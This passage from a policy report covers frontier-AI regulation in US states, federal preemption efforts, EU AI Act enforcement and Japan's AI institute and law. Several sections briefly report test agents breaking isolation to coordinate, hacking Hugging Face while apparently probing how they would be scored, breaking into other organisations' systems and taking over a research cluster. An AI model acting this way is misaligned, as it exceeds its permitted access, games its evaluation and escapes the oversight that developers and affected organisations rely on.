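| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
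| Start | 2025, had Newsom signed it | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both laws became more favourable to developers as legislators worked on them, but not on every point. In the summer of 2025, SB 53 still required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. It got only a small part of this. California may accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own, but no outside agreement excuses a company from publishing its framework. Anthropic endorsed the bill, noting that it and several competitors already published such documents.

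The changes in New York were larger. The version passed in June set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But it kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's, and added an oversight office. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of the law after Hochul signed it, although they also wanted a federal one.

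Removing the ban mattered most because only a ban lets a state stop a dangerous decision, and neither state now has that power. A duty to publish makes such decisions easier for outsiders to see.

Illinois went further on audits than California or New York. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported that Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision in June 2026, and that it borrows from the Californian and New York laws, which require developers of large models to write protocols against catastrophes. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reported that by August Illinois had become the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits are annual. California had given up its own audit requirement eleven months earlier.

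Two other Californian bills address the reliability of auditors. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, by Jerry McNerney, private bodies approved by the state would certify models, and developers with a certificate would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. Such a scheme might attract companies that would resist a mandatory audit, but it would also give certifiers a reason to be lenient, since developers would choose among them.

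### The moratorium and the executive order

While the states were drafting these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to block them by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. On 1 July, the Republican-controlled Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Republican lawmakers circulated new language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Congress left the new language out of the annual defence bill after resistance from both parties, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026).

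Donald Trump then acted without Congress. Trump's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, gives federal bodies several tasks:

- The Justice Department sets up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows, and agencies consider similar conditions on other grants.
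- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.
- White House advisers draft a federal law that would preempt state ones but leave child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI alone.

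None of this repeals state laws, which remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) noted a week later. The task force can sue, but a judge has to agree that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal one, and there is no federal AI statute. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued throughout that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state AI laws.

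The order's deadlines mostly slipped. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January, and two members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act on its list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The list was due on 11 March. It was still stalled around June, as was the work of the two commissions, according to Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time*. On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's would be preempted wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

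The task force's first real target was Colorado's act, which the state passed in 2024 to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law would force it to redesign its Grok model to reflect the state's idea of fairness. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, calling the law discriminatory because it permitted some measures to promote diversity (CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*). The government joined xAI's lawsuit instead of starting its own, so the Los Angeles Times's June report of no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law is accurate only if it excludes lawsuits started by others.

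Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement for the act on 14 May, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but federal pressure was not the only cause. Polis had been uneasy about the original act since he signed it, and businesses in the state had lobbied against it for two years.

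A White House letter seems to have been enough to stop an AI safety bill in Utah. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, called for safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower rights, with the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

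The overall effect on the states is harder to see. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 at the same point in 2025. The number of states passing them fell proportionally more, from 39 to 29. However, ten legislatures were still in session, and he found no simple link to party or to the amount of broadband money at stake. He did find a shift towards child safety and data centres, two subjects the order had promised to spare. The shift looks like a result of the order, although legislators had their own reasons to take up both subjects.

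Companies can challenge these laws in court without the president's help. Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argues that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. If the appeal judges apply their strictest test, they could endanger disclosure rules generally, including SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. In 2025 California settled for disclosure instead of liability and audits, partly because disclosure was easier to defend, so a broad ruling would leave the state with very little.

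In August the Justice Department also sided with Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), a dispute that has little to do with winning a technological race.

### How positions changed in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The platform disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.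 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks.

California's SB 53 may not have required anyone to report the attack. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. It also covers models that deceive their developer, but only where the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A law drafted around disasters can easily leave out near misses that would warn of one.

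Several companies then asked for rules. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation, Reuters reported. Three days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Amodei's second essay, in November, set out his principles for AI laws.

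On 21 September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, at the expense of paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The claim may well fail, since public statements in favor of slowing down are not obviously an agreement to do it. But competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a slowdown among themselves, so a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down has a practical reason to ask for a law.

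Trump refused. By 14 September he had declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

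Six companies publicly promised external audits in the accord, a year after California removed audits from SB 53. Their promise undercuts the claim that audits are unworkable. Still, a signatory can pick a lenient auditor or ignore the findings without being fined, whereas Illinois requires the audit by law.

### China, growth and what developers want

The administration bases its case mainly on competition with other countries. Executive Order 14365 says the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. Trump has also argued that conflicting state rules are too risky because the industry is spending trillions of dollars and driving the economy. The order adds that fifty sets of rules are hardest on start-ups and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders.

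The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, almost all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. In December, CCIA president Matt Schruers argued, more persuasively, that some states require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company operating nationally cannot easily satisfy both.

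The argument that regulation burdens start-ups applies to some laws much more than others. Colorado's original act covered even businesses that only used AI to choose job applicants. But a company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of California's SB 53 and all the main duties of New York's RAISE Act. New York copied much of California's text and Illinois built on both, so these laws are not a patchwork of fifty regimes either. A large developer has to meet different reporting deadlines and undergo one extra audit, which costs little compared with a training run.

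The China argument is also weaker for some rules than for others. A ban on releasing a model could delay an American company by months, but a requirement to secure its systems could help the United States stay ahead by making its models harder to steal. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American companies' trained models. He suggests a law requiring the companies to fix this before they train stronger ones.

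Sceptics of the developers complain instead that companies ask for regulation when they can already meet the rules or when federal rules would displace stricter state ones. There is some evidence for both claims. SB 53 largely requires what its corporate supporters were already doing. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. OpenAI changed its position in September 2026 by calling for mandatory rules, but this did not by itself settle whether states could set stricter ones.

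Embedded evaluators are harder to explain on the sceptics' view, since they go beyond what any of the state laws requires. A better test of that view is whether a developer would support a federal floor, which would set binding rules for the whole country without shielding the developer from California's laws.

### The election and the bills in Congress

By December Congress was working on that question. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The draft was a compromise, and both sides criticized it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year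 preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models above the 10^26-calculation threshold and would bar states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep control over most other matters, including the protection of minors.

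Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to the Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). By 1 December they led by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress sits from January 2027.

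On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act from a ceiling on state rules to a floor, so federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before a model's release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Those requirements would be much stricter than any of the state laws.

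Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass AI legislation. Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president also keeps his veto. Overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, which means winning over eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that he thought strong legislation was now much more likely, and compared with the old Congress, he is right. Wiblin, who wants strict rules, doubts that there are yet enough votes to override a veto of a strong bill.

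Democrats can take some steps on AI without Trump's agreement. Committees can call developers to testify under oath, and leading House Democrats have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Wiblin wants such hearings to establish how OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters, since he thinks the public hasn't been told everything. Congress could also use spending bills, which a president finds hard to veto, to fund more testing staff at CAISI or to bar the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws.

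The executive order and the task force remain in place. The outgoing Congress returned to work on 9 November with a defence bill still to finish, and Republicans had tried to insert preemption into a defence bill a year earlier. By the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She could probably get the Act through the House that way, but she would lose her best-placed advocate with the Republican senators whose votes it needs.

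## The European Union's AI Office and the postponed AI Act duties

Frontier developers have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025, and the EU has been able to fine them since August 2026. Its AI Office belongs to the same international network as UK AISI and CAISI, but it can demand documents and access to models, whereas those two have to ask for them. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by a year or more, but it left the duties on frontier developers almost unchanged.

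### An office that supervises and promotes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), about six months before the AI Act, the law the office enforces, came into force. According to National Law Review, the office is part of the Commission's department for communications networks and technology and follows that department's annual plan.

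Under the same decision, the office must also help speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI, so it both supervises developers and promotes their technology. When the Commission set out the office's structure in May 2024, it planned more than 140 staff in five units: one for AI safety, one for regulation and compliance, and three for research, innovation and socially useful applications. CAISI has a similar conflict of roles, but the AI Office has strong legal powers, so the risk is more that it will hesitate to use them.

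The AI Office may also have too few staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The law of July 2026 calls on the Commission to give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent technical experts. But this request is in a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, and doesn't specify an amount of money.

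### What developers have to do

The AI Act bans a few practices, places duties on high-risk uses, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, every company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The company must also tell businesses that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do.

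Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. The law presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the Californian and New York laws, so it covers more models. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, as Newsom complained in California, but the EU's rule is more flexible. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below it if its impact is equivalent.

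The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open models are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk.

A developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model, and the office does not have to test the model first.

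### The powers since August 2026

For the first year the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, pointed out just before that changed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to take four kinds of step:

1. It can request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The request has to give a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers.
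2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including source code.
3. It can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
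4. It can fine the developer.

The law calls the third step a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. A little oddly, *Article 93* lets the Commission ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, while a recall, which is far more drastic, need only be "necessary and appropriate". A company facing a recall would surely argue in court that the Commission should have evaluated the model first.

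*Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, or about eleven days of sales. A company of that size can afford this, but the amount is hundreds of times the $3 million that New York can charge for a repeat violation. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission has to show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

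The EU can punish a developer for refusing access to a model, a power that British MPs found their own country lacked. The power is less effective if the developer does not sell the model in Europe.

### How the Code of Practice came about

The AI Act describes the duties on providers of systemic-risk models in a few broad sentences. The Commission organised a Code of Practice to explain what those duties mean in practice. Thirteen independent experts, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, smaller companies, academics, rights holders and campaign groups, commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

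The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that signing is voluntary. The Code is a way to show compliance with the law, not a substitute for it. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it fulfils them.

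The drafts changed most on which risks developers must always assess. Early versions included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider, and civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that Parliament had passed. The final text partly addressed their objection by requiring developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying the systemic risks their model poses. But only four risks always require a full assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Britain had removed bias from its institute's focus a month before the third draft appeared.

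On copyright, the final text of the Code no longer asked developers to check how outside suppliers had collected the datasets they provided. Organisations of writers, musicians and publishers said that the Code failed to protect their members' work. Campaigners also complained that the drafters had met separately with the largest developers.

The safety chapter stayed fairly demanding. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess a systemic-risk model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory searched properly and found nobody qualified. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days.

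Companies disagreed about the result:

| Position | Companies | Reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others | Google warned that the rules might slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | It said that the other parts, especially on copyright, would harm innovation |
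| Signed nothing | Meta | It said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act |

No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI's choice is the most informative. The company had often attacked regulation, but it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and rejected the ones on copyright and transparency, so safety rules were not the main obstacle for xAI.

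### The campaign to stop the clock

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force, Mario Draghi published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. Draghi had led the European Central Bank and then the Italian government, so his criticism of EU rules was hard to dismiss as self-interested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed out on digital technology. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and worried that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law overlapped and would hold back European companies.

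Draghi blamed not only regulation but also fragmented national markets and a shortage of capital, and he called for at least €750 billion of extra investment a year. Simplifying rules costs much less, which may be why the Commission acted on that part of his advice first.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called for a pause in June. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied on 4 July that there would be no pause and no grace period. Although it had asked for the pause, Mistral signed the Code of Practice later that month.

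In September Draghi made a narrower proposal, that the EU pause the high-risk rules until it understood their drawbacks better. He thought that the first parts of the AI Act had caused few problems and that the Code had clarified developers' responsibilities. On 18 November France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the delay the next day as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several laws at once.

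### What the Omnibus postponed

Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, and no later than a set date. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on a further extension if the standards are late again. Parliament and the member states adopted the law in June 2026, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin.

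| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
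| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement will leave some high-risk systems exempt well beyond the new dates. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that if a company has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years. The original law also exempted existing systems, but the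 sixteen-month delay allows many more to qualify.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision beyond general-purpose models to most AI products built on a model from the same corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot, and to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these products the office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether goods on sale comply with EU law, including the power to inspect premises. Developers of general-purpose models gained little from the law. It removed the Commission's unused power to give the Code of Practice general validity across the EU, so the Code will stay voluntary.

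### Late standards or political pressure

The Commission's stated reason for the delay is valid but incomplete. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to ensure, for example, that its data and accuracy are good enough, but relies on technical standards to set out how a company can show this. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these by April 2025, but the standards were still unfinished when it proposed the Omnibus. Several countries had also failed to set up the authorities that would check compliance. Enforcing the rules on time would have left companies guessing how to comply, and in some countries they would have had no authority to confirm whether they had done so.

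But the standards were already late in July 2025, when the Commission's spokesman ruled out a pause. Between then and November, Draghi, France and Germany all came out in favour of a delay. Pressure therefore better explains why the Commission changed its mind when it did, though the late standards allowed it to defend the postponement.

The Omnibus also made changes that had little to do with standards. It moved AI in machinery mostly under separate product rules, as Europe's manufacturers had wanted, and extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Lawmakers kept a weaker version of companies' duty to train their staff in using AI and a simplified version of a registration requirement, both of which the Commission had proposed removing. They also cut the extra time for marking AI content from six months to four.

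The American government tried to influence the rules. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In November the Financial Times reported that Commission officials had discussed changes to the AI Act with his administration.

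The evidence that the Commission yielded to European industry in the Omnibus is much better than the evidence that it yielded to Washington. If the Omnibus had mainly been a concession to Washington, it would probably have helped OpenAI, Google and Meta as developers of models. They would have gained most from a delay to the rules on general-purpose models. European companies had also requested that delay, but the EU did not grant it. The delay it did grant mostly helps companies that make or use high-risk systems, including many European manufacturers, banks and employers. American software firms sell such systems too, and the Commission may have hoped that the delay would improve relations with Trump.

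### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first choice and says that it would use its new powers where these talks were not enough. The AI Office used those powers within the month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

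One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other, about paperwork and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The figure of 30 companies, which news reports often repeat, therefore overstates how many were being questioned about dangerous models.

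The summer's hacking incidents included an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and three cases, found by Anthropic, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

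By mid-October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, called this an investigation but reported that lawyers doubted whether the AI Act applied. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official thought the Act could apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market.

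The text gives some support to the Commission's reading. According to the wording reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt. The case is stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it was tested than for one that the company never released. There may also be an argument about timing, since the attack on Hugging Face happened in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

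In November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the reporting). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had meanwhile argued that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Unlike ministers in London, she has a way to act on that view, through the AI Act.

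Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders that month to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, they also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about, for instance, computing power and test results, because many of the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Without enough people to test models, an office with the power to demand them is not much better off than an institute that depends on developers' goodwill.

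In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January at the latest. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The proceedings would be an early test of whether it is willing to confront American developers while Trump accuses it of targeting them. It showed some willingness on 2 December, the day the new ban on sexual deepfakes took effect, when it questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It questioned them under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Breaches of the ban itself carry fines of up to €35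 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage that a frontier developer risks for failing to control a dangerous model.

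## Japan, South Korea and India: institutes alongside laws to promote AI

Japan and South Korea each founded a safety institute before passing an AI law, and both made promoting AI a purpose of their laws from the start. The EU, by contrast, postponed some of its rules after passing them. India also has an institute but relies on guidelines instead of an AI law. Of the three countries, only South Korea has backed duties on AI companies with fines, and it has suspended those fines until at least January 2027.

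### Japan's institute

Japan launched its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) on 14 February 2024, three months after Britain launched its own. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, METI. METI tasked it with examining methods for evaluating the safety of AI (*Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, including the defence ministry, the police and the agriculture ministry. The host agency and four research organisations, including RIKEN, a large national laboratory, also take part. A council led by the Cabinet Office deals with government policy on AI safety, while a steering committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, oversees its projects. Murakami is also the chief data officer of Sompo, an insurance group, according to an overview by the Japan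 AI Safety Institute (2026). Insurers mostly use AI that others have built, so her conflict of interest is milder than that of someone employed by an AI developer. Still, it is hard to imagine the British institute having a director with a second senior job.

The institute has three teams, one for strategy, one for evaluation and research, and one for security, and it carries out joint research with its partner organisations. This is a small change since 2024, when Araujo and colleagues noted that it planned no research of its own. The institute has mostly produced practical guides for companies, on topics such as attacking one's own AI system to find its weaknesses, checking data quality and responding to incidents. A working group, drawn mainly from the private sector, studies particular uses such as healthcare and robotics.

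This work helps a hospital or a robot maker use AI more safely, but the government learns little from it about what an unreleased frontier model can do. The government seems to have noticed this gap in 2026. In July the cabinet called for a large expansion of the institute's capabilities, working with developers and foreign agencies, because models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had increased the danger of cyber attacks (Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*). It also wanted early access to new models so that Japan could prepare before people used them widely, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, which cites The Japan Times. UK AISI had had this kind of access since 2023, but was about to struggle to keep it.

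### A law without penalties

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled that it preferred strong regulation of AI, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law that parliament approved on 28 May 2025, usually called the AI Promotion Act, is very different. It is meant to promote innovation while reducing risks. An outline by Japan's Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its citizens were worried about the technology.

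The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), contains no fines, licences or computing thresholds, and it does not mention the safety institute. Most of its articles tell the government to do something, such as fund research, share computing facilities or train specialists. A few of them could be used when an AI system causes harm:

1. Under Article 13, the government sets guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms.
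2. Under Article 16, it analyses cases in which improper use or development of AI has infringed people's rights, and considers what to do about them.
3. On the basis of that analysis, it gives guidance and advice to the companies and researchers concerned, provides information or takes "other necessary measures".
4. Under Article 7, companies that develop or use AI commercially "must cooperate" with the government's measures.

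The prime minister chairs a new AI Strategic Headquarters made up of the full cabinet. Under Article 25, it can ask companies for help when it considers this particularly necessary.

The Act sets no penalty for companies that ignore the advice. The government could publish its findings and let customers react. The Act does not expressly mention naming companies, but the power to take other measures is broad enough to make this plausible. The government could also use existing privacy, copyright or criminal laws, or ask parliament for a new law. An investigation under Article 16 would at least give it evidence for doing so.

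This could work fairly well with a Japanese company that wants public contracts and good relations with ministries, but it is less likely to work with an American developer. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the parliamentary debates made clear that the Act should also apply to foreign companies. However, a developer in California that declines to answer the Japanese government's questions risks only bad publicity. Article 7 also puts the duty to cooperate in the same sentence as an instruction to use AI actively and create new industries, so a company could comply with much of the article by using more AI.

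The government has mainly used the Act for planning so far. It adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and released a draft revision six months later (Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*). The cabinet approved the final version on 14 July 2026. The revised plan strengthens the institute and aims to develop Japanese AI and avoid excessive dependence on particular countries or companies. According to CoinGeek, the cabinet is open to strict rules and penalties for the misuse of AI. A plan is easier to revise than a statute, and the government reacted to Mythos within about three months. But neither the revised plan nor the Act requires Anthropic or any other developer to give Japan its models.

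### South Korea's AI Basic Act

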